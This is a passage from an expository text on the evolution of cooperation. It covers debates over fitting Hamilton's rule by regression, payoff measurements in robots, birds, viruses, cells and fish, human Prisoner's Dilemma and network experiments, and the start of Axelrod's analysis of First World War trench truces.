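| Two jealous birds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Their two victims | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Six other birds | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The equation fits these numbers perfectly with a = 1, c = 1 and b = 3. Biologists usually read positive values of b and c as a sign of costly cooperation, and we have used these same values for the donation game. But the jealous birds harm their partners. The fitted b is 3 because the jealous birds choose partners who would have had many offspring anyway.

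The rule still gives the correct direction of change. Jealous birds never have jealous partners, while a quarter of the others do, so r is −0.25 and rb − c is −1.75. The jealous birds leave no offspring, so the gene disappears.

The fit can also make help look like harm. In another of Allen and colleagues' examples, a nurse gives up half an offspring to raise a struggling partner's expected number from 0 to 0.5. If nurses and their partners replace the jealous birds and their victims, the fitted b is −0.5 and c is 0.5, which biologists would usually read as spite.

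### When b and c change as the gene spreads

These examples depend on individuals choosing partners by how well those partners are doing. The fitted numbers are also hard to interpret in a more ordinary case, where two helpers achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

In the game that Okasha and Martens use, helping costs the helper C and gives the partner B, and if both help, each gets an extra D. Let B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0.6, so that T = 3, R = 2.6, P = 0 and S = −1, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let r be 0.2, and let x be the share of helpers. Least squares then gives

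c = C − kD and b = B + kD, with k = [r + (1 − r)x]/(1 + r).

| Share of helpers | Fitted c | Fitted b | rb − c | Cost found by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 3.14 | −0.23 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3.30 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 3.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

The payoffs are the same in every row, but the fitted cost falls by more than a third as helpers become common. Helping spreads when more than about 58 per cent of the population helps, but a researcher who fitted b and c when one individual in ten helped would find rb less than c, and might conclude that helping can never spread.

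The last column shows the cost an experimenter would measure by making randomly chosen non-helpers help, without changing their partners. Each would lose 1 and get back 0.6 if its partner also helped. The fitted cost is lower because the fit also includes existing helpers, whose partners help more often. The gap is small here but can be large enough to change the sign of the cost. With D = 3, r = 0.5 and half the population helping, the fitted c is −0.5, so helping appears to benefit the helper, whereas in the experiment the helper would lose 0.25 on average.

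Okasha and Martens give the fitted c a causal meaning by adapting an argument of Ronald Fisher's. If the experimenter chooses non-helpers in proportions that keep a certain measure of how the types are paired constant, their average loss equals the fitted c. But r also measures how the types are paired, and keeping r constant would give a different average loss. Okasha and Martens know of no independent reason to prefer Fisher's measure, so they regard this defence as incomplete.

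Hamilton's rule can be wrong if we use the experimenter's b and c instead of the fitted ones. When 65 per cent of the population helps, the experiment gives c = 0.69 and b = 3.31. Then rb is 0.66, less than c, so the rule predicts that helping will decline. But helpers average a payoff of 1.59 and the others 1.56, so helping spreads. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, a 2018 paper by the economist Matthijs van Veelen, calls this way of defining costs and benefits counterfactual. How often the counterfactual rule fails depends on which payoffs and patterns of meeting are common in nature, which van Veelen leaves open.

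### What critics and defenders say

Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017), in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions*, argue that the fitted b and c depend on the very change they are supposed to predict. The rule can therefore "predict" only data that someone already has. Allen and colleagues had made the same point four years earlier, citing experimenters who fitted b and c to bacteria that share protection against an antibiotic. The experimenters concluded that knowing b, c and r would not let them predict the effect of changing the bacteria's biochemistry or the structure of the population.

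Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild argued in 2011 that critics misunderstand what the regression is for. They compared natural selection itself, rather than the theorist, to a statistician who works out the effects of genes by least squares and changes the population accordingly. Van Veelen finds the comparison empty. In statistics, least squares is proven for estimating an unknown relationship from noisy data, but in a theoretical model there is nothing to estimate because the modeller has already written down how fitness depends on behaviour.

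The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, offers a better defence, because he begins by accepting most of the criticism. He compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 votes in the electoral college. A breakdown of the result by state implies the national result, but it neither predicts nor causes it. Birch thinks that the general rule is still useful for sorting explanations. If a trait has become more common, the explanation must belong to one of four classes:

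| Class of explanation | rb | c | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping benefits relatives or others who share the gene | Positive | Zero or positive | Mending nets in the harbour |
| Helping benefits the helper | Zero or negative | Negative | Sweeping one's own chimney |
| Both | Positive | Negative | Sweeping chimneys where relatives live next door |
| Something besides selection contributes | Any | Any | Mutation, migration or chance |

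So if a biologist establishes that a behaviour is spreading by selection even though it lowers the lifetime number of offspring of those who perform it, they know to look for whatever brings carriers of the gene together. What brings them together isn't part of the rule, and Birch agrees that a causal explanation has to include it.

Birch also answers Allen and colleagues' example of a "hanger-on", which seeks out successful partners without affecting anyone's fitness. The fitted b is positive, as if hangers-on helped their partners. But rb equals c, so the scheme correctly implies that selection can't explain any increase in hangers-on. Birch accepts that such cases are a reason not to treat b and c as measures of what a behaviour does.

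The classification has a weakness when benefits don't simply add up. If we raise D to 2.4 in the helping game and keep r at 0.2, helping spreads from any starting share. The fitted c is 0.44 when one in ten helps and −0.2 when half do, so the explanation moves from the first row of Birch's table to the third, even though the payoffs and the pattern of meeting stay the same. Birch says the best way to challenge the general rule is to find a more useful way to divide up the causes, and van Veelen has since proposed one.

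### A family of rules that are always right

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, starts from the fact that many different regression equations, not only the one with p and q, each yield a rule that is always right. Both sides had largely overlooked this.

If we leave the partner out and fit w = a − cp + e, the same algebra shows that the gene spreads if and only if c is negative. In the harbour with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, this fitted c is −0.5, and the gene spreads. But the equation makes mending someone else's nets look good for the mender, because it leaves out the partners who mend nets in return. Nobody would use this rule for social behaviour, although it gets the direction of selection right as reliably as rb > c. Van Veelen concludes that always being right cannot be a reason to prefer rb > c.

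We can also add a term. If we fit

w = a − cp + b₁q + b₂pq + e,

the product pq is 1 only when both partners carry the gene, so b₂ measures the extra benefit of helping together. The gene now spreads if and only if

rb₁ + r₂b₂ > c,

where r₂ is the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier. The biologist David Queller proposed this rule in 1985. In the helping game with D = 0.6, the fitted values are c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 0.6 whether helpers are rare or common. Only r₂ changes as the gene spreads, and it describes who meets whom, not what helping does.

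This suggests how to choose among the rules. Van Veelen takes coefficients that change with the make-up of the population as a sign that the fitted equation has left something out. A modeller can avoid the problem completely by fitting the equation already in the model. Someone with field data has to use ordinary statistical tests to decide which terms to include, and may not have enough data to do so.

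The journal eLife published van Veelen's paper together with its reviews. One of the three reviewers rejected the paper outright, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact, so adding terms to improve its fit makes no sense. The reviewer also predicted that the paper would not change minds. Van Veelen replied that he agrees the rule is exact, but that the other rules are exact too. This answers the objection, and another reviewer said so after reading the revised version.

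The other reviewer had noted that many users of the general rule say they are only describing a population, not inferring anything about it. The reviewer thought this was legitimate unless those users also call the coefficients "costs" and "benefits" or write that the rule predicts something, because such claims need the statistical checks that the users say they are not doing.

The remaining reviewer thought the paper might help to reconcile the two sides but doubted it would be practical. Field biologists can rarely estimate even b, c and r, and more often test whether closer relatives help each other more. This concern is the most serious of the three, because every extra term also adds a risk of overfitting. Van Veelen answers that comparisons of relatedness remain useful, but that the field could be more ambitious.

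Some defenders of Hamilton's approach already allow for extra terms. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* lists a separate term for non-additive effects as one option, depending on which causes a biologist wants to separate. In a commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), Benjamin Allen, who co-wrote both of the critical papers above, welcomed van Veelen's work as part of an emerging framework.

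Van Veelen's argument calls field tests of Hamilton's rule into question. A 2014 review by the biologist Andrew Bourke covered 12 studies that set out to test the rule. According to van Veelen, all 12 rest on the mistaken idea that the regression version could turn out to be false. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* describes the typical procedure, in which researchers take an existing behaviour, estimate its costs and benefits by regression, and check whether rb exceeds c. Van Veelen argues that this tests neither the regression version nor the counterfactual one.

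Such studies may still discover facts that are worth knowing whatever one thinks of Hamilton's rule. For example, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that birds that help feed others' chicks are less likely to survive.

### A test with b, c and r fixed in advance

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated the evolution of small wheeled robots to test the version of the rule that can fail. Evolving real robots for hundreds of generations would have been impractical, but they had shown earlier that real robots with evolved genes behaved much like the simulated ones.

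Eight robots and eight food items shared an arena 50 centimetres square. A robot that pushed an item to the white wall could keep it and earn c, or share it and earn nothing while the other seven split a total of b equally. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network that steered the robot and determined whether it shared. The genes started with random values, so at first the robots shared about half of the food.

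Waibel and colleagues set r by filling groups with clones. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, for example, two robots picked at random are clones of each other three times out of four, so r is 0.75. They combined five values of r, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of c to b. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. Robots that scored more points were more likely to pass on their genes.

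Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will evolve if r is greater than c/b. That is what happened at every ratio:

| | Sharing after 500 generations |
|---|---|
| r below c/b | Close to none |
| r equal to c/b | About half, as at the start, but very different from one population to another |
| r above c/b | Close to all |

The middle row, where r equals c/b, is a good check because selection should favour neither sharing nor keeping, so populations should diverge by chance. A standardised measure of the variation between populations was 0.204 there, compared with 0.015 when r was lower and 0.018 when it was higher.

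The prediction could have failed, because biologists usually derive Hamilton's rule by assuming that genes have small, separate effects, and these robots' genes did not meet that assumption. In two of the treatments, Waibel and colleagues introduced single mutations into 4,000 robots. More than 40 per cent of the mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases a mutation's effect depended on which version of another gene the robot had. If robots with r = 0.25 had evolved to share when c/b was 0.75, the prediction would have been wrong. But a researcher who fitted b and c to each generation in which selection increased sharing would still have found rb greater than c.

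But the experiment doesn't settle the dispute about non-additive benefits. A shared item was worth the same to the other robots whether or not they shared too, so b and c could not change as sharing spread. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that non-additive interactions are common in nature and are one of the main reasons biologists find costs and benefits so hard to measure. A follow-up could make shared food worth more to robots that also share. If the experimenters fixed that bonus in advance, Queller's rule would predict how common sharing has to be before it spreads, and the results could prove the rule wrong.

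## Measure the payoffs, then test the model on new cases

Waibel, Floreano and Keller knew b and c exactly because they set both values in their simulation. Biologists who study living animals rarely know them exactly. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, gives the example of apes that groom each other. An ape probably benefits from losing its lice, but nobody has worked out how many more offspring it will have as a result. Stevens and Hauser (2004) similarly complain that the fitness costs and benefits are ambiguous in field reports of reciprocity in fish, vampire bats and primates.

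Some researchers have avoided the problem by setting the payoffs themselves, and others by studying organisms that breed fast enough for them to measure fitness directly.

### Blue jays that played for food

In 1995 Clements and Stephens had captive blue jays play repeated games for food. The birds did not cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they readily cooperated in a mutualistic game with no temptation to cheat. Stevens and Stephens followed this up with a new apparatus in *The economic basis of cooperation* (2004). Two jays in neighbouring chambers each hopped onto one of two perches, and each choice sent food pellets to the bird's own cup, its partner's cup or a bin that neither could reach. The researchers could create different games by changing where the pellets started.

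They first trained each pair on a game in which only cooperation paid, until both birds cooperated in at least 75 per cent of trials for three days running. They then switched to one of three other games for 1,700 trials:

| Game | T, R, P, S in pellets | R − T | S − P | Both cooperated, last third of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only (training) | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Opponent control | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% |
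| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 2, 0 | −2 | −2 | 5% |
| Defect only | 4, 2, 2, 0 | −2 | −2 | 6% |

If the birds had chosen perches at random, both would have cooperated in 25 per cent of trials.

In the last two games, cooperating earns a bird 2 fewer pellets than defecting, whatever its partner does. But two cooperators do better than two defectors only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so only there could repetition make cooperation worthwhile. By the formula for repeated meetings, this could happen if the chance of another round was above (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. These birds met well over a thousand times, yet they behaved almost exactly as they did in the game where cooperation could never be worthwhile. Their behaviour could be predicted from the immediate payoffs but not from the benefits of a long relationship.

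One possible reason is that jays care little about food they will get later. Other experiments with animals suggest that a delay of one second can cut the value of food by as much as half. In the formula, w then has to include this loss of value as well as the chance of another round. If pellets from the next round are worth 0.3 times as much to the bird as pellets now, w is at most 0.3, however long the game lasts.

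Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already tested this idea. Eight jays chose freely, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. The apparatus forced each jay's partner either to play Tit-for-Tat or to defect every time. In some treatments the birds could eat after every round. In others the food piled up in a transparent box, which opened after every fourth round.

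When the partner always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether or not the food piled up. When the partner played Tit-for-Tat and the birds ate after every round, five of the eight gradually stopped cooperating. Cooperation stayed high on average over 1,000 trials only when the partner played Tit-for-Tat and the food piled up.

Suppose a jay thinks only about its next meal, and its partner starts by cooperating. If a meal covers one round, the jay gets 6 pellets by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If a meal covers four rounds, it gets 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 by defecting throughout and 16 by cooperating throughout. (It could get 18 by defecting only in the fourth round, but its partner would then start the next four rounds by defecting.)

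This is good evidence about what causes stable cooperation, because the researchers changed the partner's strategy and the timing of the food separately and found that stable cooperation needed both changes. It is weaker evidence about cooperation in the wild. Stephens and colleagues accept that their method of stabilising cooperation was special, and ask what could make wild animals less impatient. The jays were also more forgiving than Tit-for-Tat, cooperating about half the time after a partner had defected on them. Finally, the payoffs were food pellets rather than offspring, so the experiments test how jays learn from food, not which strategies natural selection favours.

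Coal tits did not cooperate in a similar experiment by Bautista and Martín, even in a weak version of the repeated dilemma. Carter (2014) warns in *The reciprocity controversy* against concluding from such results that animals do not return favours. Carter argues that reciprocity seems rare outside humans mainly because researchers came to define it as some version of Tit-for-Tat. The original, broader idea has plenty of support.

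### A Prisoner's Dilemma between viruses

Φ6 is a virus that infects bacteria. When several enter the same cell, they share the proteins that each one's genes produce. A virus that makes less of the shared protein and takes more of it is a defector.

The biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao grew six lines of the virus Φ6. Three lines had five viruses for every bacterium, so most viruses shared a cell. The other three had one virus for every 500 bacteria, so most viruses had a cell to themselves. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024), a review that Turner co-wrote, reports that over 250 generations the crowded lines became better at competing inside shared cells but worse at reproducing when they had a cell to themselves.

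In 1999 Turner and Chao worked out the payoffs for one virus from a crowded line, called ΦH2, and its ancestor. They set the fitness of an ancestor among other ancestors at 1, and found the other three payoffs as follows:

- They mixed the two types in different proportions, measured how well ΦH2 did relative to the ancestor, and drew a line through the results. Where ΦH2 was very rare, the line gave it a fitness of 1.99. This is T.
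- They let the two types infect separate cells, so that ΦH2 could not exploit the ancestor. Its fitness was then 0.83. This is P.
- Where ΦH2 was almost universal, it did 1.28 times as well as the few remaining ancestors. An ancestor surrounded by ΦH2 therefore has a fitness of 0.83/1.28 = 0.65. This is S.

| | Among ancestors | Among ΦH2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | R = 1 | S = 0.65 |
| ΦH2 | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

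This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody chose the numbers to make it one. The closest comparison is between P and S. P exceeds S only if ΦH2 still outcompetes the ancestor when nearly every virus is ΦH2, and it did so in every mixture Turner and Chao tried, including one with 90 per cent ΦH2.

The table also explains why the crowded lines ended up less fit. ΦH2 spreads at any frequency, but once it has taken over, its fitness is 0.83, down from the ancestor's 1.

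In a 2003 paper, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, Turner and Chao grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions. All the viruses in a cell were descended from one individual, so a virus that made more protein helped its own copies. They then competed the resulting cooperators against selfish viruses. From the new measurements, they predicted that the two types would coexist, as in a Snowdrift game. A payoff table for Φ6 therefore describes two particular strains, and can stop applying once either of them evolves.

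Biologists still don't know how ΦH2 cheats. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it may be better at getting its genome packed into the shared protein shells. Preliminary data link its poor performance when alone to one of its three genome segments.

Another problem is that the table describes encounters between two players, while an average of five viruses shared each cell. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) instead uses Turner and Chao's data in a model of collective action. *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve* (Chao and Elena, 2017) also models groups, in which each virus divides its effort between copying its own genome and making shared proteins. A virus alone in a cell does best with an even split. When m viruses share a cell, they evolve to devote a fraction 1 − 1/m of their effort to copying themselves, which is four fifths for a group of five.

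If we call the even split cooperation and the four-fifths split defection, their equations give payoffs to compare with the measured ones:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ6, measured | 1.99 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Model with five viruses per cell | 1.26 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The model gets the order of the payoffs right, but it greatly overestimates how damaging universal defection was in the laboratory. This does not refute the model, because Chao and Elena based it on a different virus, and ΦH2 may not have finished evolving. But nobody could have noticed the difference if Turner and Chao had measured only the order of the payoffs.

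Chao and Elena also consider viruses that have lost so many genes that they make no shared proteins. Such viruses exist, and their short genomes are quicker to copy. With five viruses per cell, a copying advantage of about 7 per cent is enough to turn the model's Prisoner's Dilemma into a Snowdrift game. These extreme defectors cannot reproduce without help, so a population can't consist of them alone.

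### Cells whose game depends on their surroundings

Yeast can feed on table sugar by releasing an enzyme that breaks it into simpler sugars. Most of these drift away to other cells, including cells that save energy by not making the enzyme. According to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, the type of game depends on how much energy producers use to make the enzyme and what share of the simpler sugars they capture. Non-producers can take over (a Prisoner's Dilemma), the two types can coexist (Snowdrift), or producers can take over.

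A producer surrounded by non-producers does better than they do only if the sugar it keeps adds more to its growth than making the enzyme takes away, so the sign of S − P depends on two things that a biologist can measure. Jeff Gore and colleagues could also adjust one side of the comparison. According to *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities*, they engineered producers that could not make the nutrient histidine, which let them tune how well producers grew relative to non-producers.

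We usually call the yeast cells that make the enzyme cooperators because we assume that a population does best when every cell makes it. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can do better. A modeller who writes R > P because the behaviour is called cooperation has still not checked whether an all-producer population is the most productive.

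Cancer researchers have used a method much like Turner and Chao's. Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues grew lung cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib together with resistant cells, in different proportions. In a game where players meet at random, each type's growth rate should follow a straight line as the proportions change, and the two ends of the line give two of the payoffs. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* describes such a line for the resistant cells. The experimenters repeated the measurements with and without the drug, and with and without a type of supporting cell found in tumours. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* notes that earlier work had used payoff tables without measuring the payoffs directly.

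The cells played a different kind of game when the drug and the supporting cells were both present. The payoffs therefore depended on the cells' surroundings as well as the cells themselves, so a payoff table from one dish could be wrong for another.

The numbers also depend on the model used to interpret the growth data. In 2026, *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* fitted a model of competing species to the same data. It reports that two earlier analyses, one using the replicator equation, also described the data adequately. In all three models, the drug slows sensitive cells but does not slow resistant cells growing alone. The models differ in how the two types affect each other, and a good fit to these experiments is not enough to choose between them.

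A stricter test is to apply the idea to a new case. Adaptive therapy adjusts a cancer drug over time so that sensitive cells survive to compete with resistant ones. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy*, also from 2026, cites the dish experiments as conceptual support for such treatments. The researchers expected adaptive therapy with alectinib to help mice with lung cancer, but it was not a beneficial alternative. The mouse study did not test the payoff tables themselves, so they may be right for the dish, but its result is a good reason not to plan treatment around them without evidence from living tumours.

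### Half a payoff table for sticklebacks

When a predator approaches a shoal of sticklebacks, one or two fish often swim out to inspect it. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used mirrors to give a stickleback an apparent companion. The fish went closer to the predator if the reflection kept up and stopped if it fell behind. Milinski concluded that inspecting fish play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and use something like Tit-for-Tat.

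Arnold calls this study a kind of running gag because authors cite it whenever they need empirical support for Axelrod's model. A fish may keep going with a companion simply because it is safer that way, not to reward the companion for cooperating. After ten years of debate, Milinski and Geoffrey Parker concluded in 1997 that it was impossible to tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all.

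The difficulty is easier to see in the payoffs that Dugatkin and Alfieri give for inspection, which are those of the shovelling story. Both fish get the benefit B of learning about the predator. A lone inspector bears the whole risk C of approaching it, and two inspectors share that risk. Suppose that inspecting alone adds 4 in 1,000 to a fish's risk of death. The game then depends on how much the information lowers each fish's later risk:

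| Later risk falls by | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1, −1, 0, −3 | Inspecting isn't worthwhile, even together |
| 3 in 1,000 | 3, 1, 0, −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 in 1,000 | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Snowdrift |

In *Cooperation under predation risk*, Milinski, Lüthi and colleagues (1997) measured how dangerous it is for a fish to approach a predator. They mounted dead sticklebacks on wires and moved them by remote control towards hungry pike, stopping 10 to 60 centimetres away before pulling them back. They used dead fish because bold live fish may go closer as a result of being better at escaping.

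At the closest distances, a fish on its own had a nearly 90 per cent risk of being caught, while each fish in a side-by-side pair had a risk of about 50 per cent. The assumption that two inspectors split the risk was therefore about right. A fish that hung back one and a half body lengths behind its partner took only about a tenth of the pair's total risk. The researchers also found no sign that a visit discourages the pike from attacking afterwards.

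They did not measure B. Milinski and colleagues point out that nobody had shown by experiment that fish gain information through inspection, let alone how much safer it makes them. Without B, we can't tell which row of the table the fish are in, even if we measure C very accurately.

A new experiment may at least settle whether the fish are responding to each other's cooperation. *Revisiting the cooperative predator inspection debate*, a conference talk from December 2025, describes a replication with automatic tracking and the controls that the original lacked. Each fish faces a model of either a predator or a plant that offers refuge, and its partner either can or cannot see and approach the model too. Each of the four conditions has 25 pairs. If sticklebacks follow a partner towards a harmless plant just as they do towards a predator, a liking for company would be enough to explain the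 1987 result. The talk's summary describes the work as ongoing and gives no results.

It is sometimes possible to test a model without measuring its payoffs. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently* starts from the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one individual takes a risk. Suppose each of n fish inspects with probability p. A fish has no reason to prefer either option if the cost of inspecting equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else will inspect, so

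(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = C/B.

If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, each fish should inspect 75 per cent of the time in a pair but only 29 per cent of the time in a group of five. The figures depend on C/B, but p must fall as the group grows, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost and neither changes with group size.

The guppies did the opposite, inspecting more in larger groups. This may be because companions dilute the risk, as they did for Milinski and colleagues' sticklebacks, so C falls as the group grows. Someone would have to measure the risk in guppy groups of different sizes to find out.

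### People who know the odds of another round

In experiments with people, economists can set both the payoffs and the chance of another round, w. Players earn points worth money, and after each round a computer decides at random whether the game continues. The economists know the amounts of money and w before anyone plays, though they don't know exactly how much players also care about fairness.

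In 2011 Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published an experiment that kept T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and varied R and w. Each person played many repeated games with different partners. The table gives the share of Tit-for-Tat players that would make Tit-for-Tat a better choice than always defecting, calculated in the same way as for the earlier model of repeated meetings:

| R | w | Share of Tit-for-Tat needed | Play after experience |
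|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No share is enough | Mostly defection |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | Mostly defection |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | Mixed |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | Mostly defection |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | Cooperation common |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | Cooperation common |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium for five of the six groups (every row but the first), but it became common only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player who was quite pessimistic about the partner. With R = 40 and w = 1/2, by contrast, a player should start by cooperating only if they are at least 72 per cent sure that their partner will do the same.

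Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey found a similar pattern across many experiments. People cooperate more when w is higher and when mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. The share of cooperative partners a person would need for cooperating to be the better choice predicts behaviour better than whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Most people's choices fit one of three simple strategies: always defecting, Tit-for-Tat or Grim.

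These results help researchers choose among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. A researcher can calculate the needed share from T, R, P, S and w before the experiment, without fitting anything to the players' choices. The share could easily have failed to predict cooperation. It is still only a rough guide. In the row with R = 48 and w = 1/2, a player needs only 38 per cent of partners to cooperate, yet cooperation did not become the norm.

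### Two experiments on networks

Some simulations suggested that cooperation does especially well on irregular networks, where a few individuals have many neighbours. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 1,229 people. They placed some on a square grid, with four neighbours each, and others on an irregular network. Each person chose one action for all their neighbours, and the payoffs from each neighbour were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Cooperation settled at the same level on both networks, similar to the level researchers had found in groups with no network.

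Two years later, David Rand and colleagues found that networks can help sustain cooperation. Their players could pay c for each neighbour to give every neighbour b. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k, the number of neighbours, as the mathematical models predict. It declined when b/c was k or less, or when the experimenters gave people new neighbours after every round. The decline with reshuffled neighbours shows that keeping the same neighbours mattered.

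The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared two shapes of network, while Rand and colleagues compared fixed neighbours with changing ones. Rand and colleagues also suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because cooperation in them was not productive enough. In Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game, cooperating costs 3 if the neighbour cooperates and nothing if the neighbour defects, so b/c has no single value. But taking b as 10 and c as 3 gives a ratio of about 3.3, which is too low for a grid with four neighbours.

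That explanation is not quite enough. Taylor and Nowak's method for networks works for any four payoffs, so we can apply it to the grid without inventing a b and a c. It turns the payoffs into T = 7.5, R = 7, P = 0 and S = 2.5. This is a Snowdrift game in which five sixths of the population should cooperate, but fewer than half did in the experiment.

The more likely problem is the update rule. Taylor and Nowak's method assumes that individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to spread their behaviour to neighbouring places. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people responded to their neighbours' actions but ignored their neighbours' earnings. A person was more likely to cooperate after a round in which they and many of their neighbours had cooperated. If nobody copies high earners, a well-connected person who earns a lot has no special influence, and there is no reason to expect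 an irregular network to increase cooperation.

It is then surprising that b/c > k worked so well in the other experiment, because the usual derivation depends on successful behaviour spreading. The same condition also follows more simply from a cooperator's own payoff. A cooperator with k neighbours pays kc and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates. With just one cooperative neighbour, the cooperator comes out ahead when b > kc, or b/c > k. If b = 6 and c = 1, one cooperative neighbour leaves a person with four neighbours 2 ahead, but a person with six neighbours only breaks even. People who keep cooperating unless they lose money could therefore produce the same threshold without copying anyone.

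The condition successfully predicted the results of Rand and colleagues' experiment, but those results can't show which of these explanations is right. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by charging everyone the same fee each round. The fee should make people who stop cooperating when they lose money give up sooner, but it shouldn't affect people who copy successful neighbours, because it wouldn't change who earns more than whom.

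### Forecasting experiments that the model has not seen

The needed share indicates where to expect cooperation among experienced players, but it doesn't explain how that cooperation develops. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model partly explains this, and it predicts cooperation as well as far more complicated methods do. In the model, a person's first move with a new partner depends on how far w exceeds the value at which exactly half of the other players would need to use Tit-for-Tat, and on how well cooperating or defecting at the start has worked for that person before.

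The familiar payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 show how experience can matter. Let w be 0.75, so that games last four rounds on average, and simplify by supposing that everyone either uses Tit-for-Tat or always defects:

| Partners who use Tit-for-Tat | Average total for Tit-for-Tat | Average total for a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 4.4 |

In the first group, people who start by cooperating usually do well and are likely to cooperate again. In the second, they usually do badly and learn to defect. Two groups with identical payoffs can therefore move apart because of who happened to cooperate early. The model of repeated meetings could account for this only by assuming that the groups had started on different sides of a threshold. In this model, the first moves come from the payoffs and from chance, and learning then leads each group toward cooperation or defection.

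The learning model also helps explain why the needed share is such a good guide. When the share is high, people who try cooperating meet too many defectors and give up, but when it is low, even a modest number of cooperative partners makes the attempt worthwhile. The share affects what people earn, so it can influence them even if they never calculate it.

Because learning takes time, the model also predicts how cooperation will change if an experiment runs longer. A formula fitted only to the average cooperation rate for each set of payoffs could not predict this. Experimenters could test the prediction by running sessions much longer than those used to fit the model, and by starting some groups with a few trained cooperators. If the model is right about learning, the trained cooperators should matter most where the needed share is neither very high nor very low.

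The model explains less about what happens after the first move, because Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimate from data how likely people are to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. These estimates are enough to forecast the next experiment, but they don't explain why people return a partner's cooperation. Nor do they show whether people would still do so outside the laboratory, where a defection can be hard to notice and a partner can leave.

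## Judge an explanation of a real event: the trench truces of the First World War

Anyone who uses a game to explain how First World War soldiers behaved has to infer their payoffs from diaries, letters and unit records, because nobody can set them. The best-known attempt is Robert Axelrod's account of the informal truces on the Western Front.

### What happened between the battles

According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Trench Warfare 1914–18*, a history by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, soldiers spent 90 per cent of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, which gave them choices that large battles did not. Ashworth collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. He found that many units had an understanding with the enemy, known as "live and let live", under which each side held back as long as the other did.

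In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod retells how some of these truces began. In November 1914 the rations came up after dark, probably at the same hour on both sides, and the firing stopped while the men fetched them. Heavy rain made attacks almost impossible, and the resulting quiet sometimes continued after the weather improved. Early on, soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but headquarters stopped this with courts martial.

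Later truces were mostly unspoken. Some German gunners fired at the same targets at the same times each day, so a British colonel could work out where the next shell would fall, and at what minute. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol.

### Axelrod's argument

Axelrod asked how the truces started, lasted and ended, and why few other wars had them. The players in his model are the small units facing each other, typically battalions of about a thousand men. Each can either shoot to kill or deliberately avoid doing damage.

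He derives the payoffs in a single paragraph. Weakening the enemy helps a unit survive if its commanders later order a major battle, so at any moment it is better to shoot, whether or not the enemy is shooting. That gives T > R and P > S. Mutual shooting hurts both units for little or no relative gain, so both prefer mutual restraint, which gives R > P.

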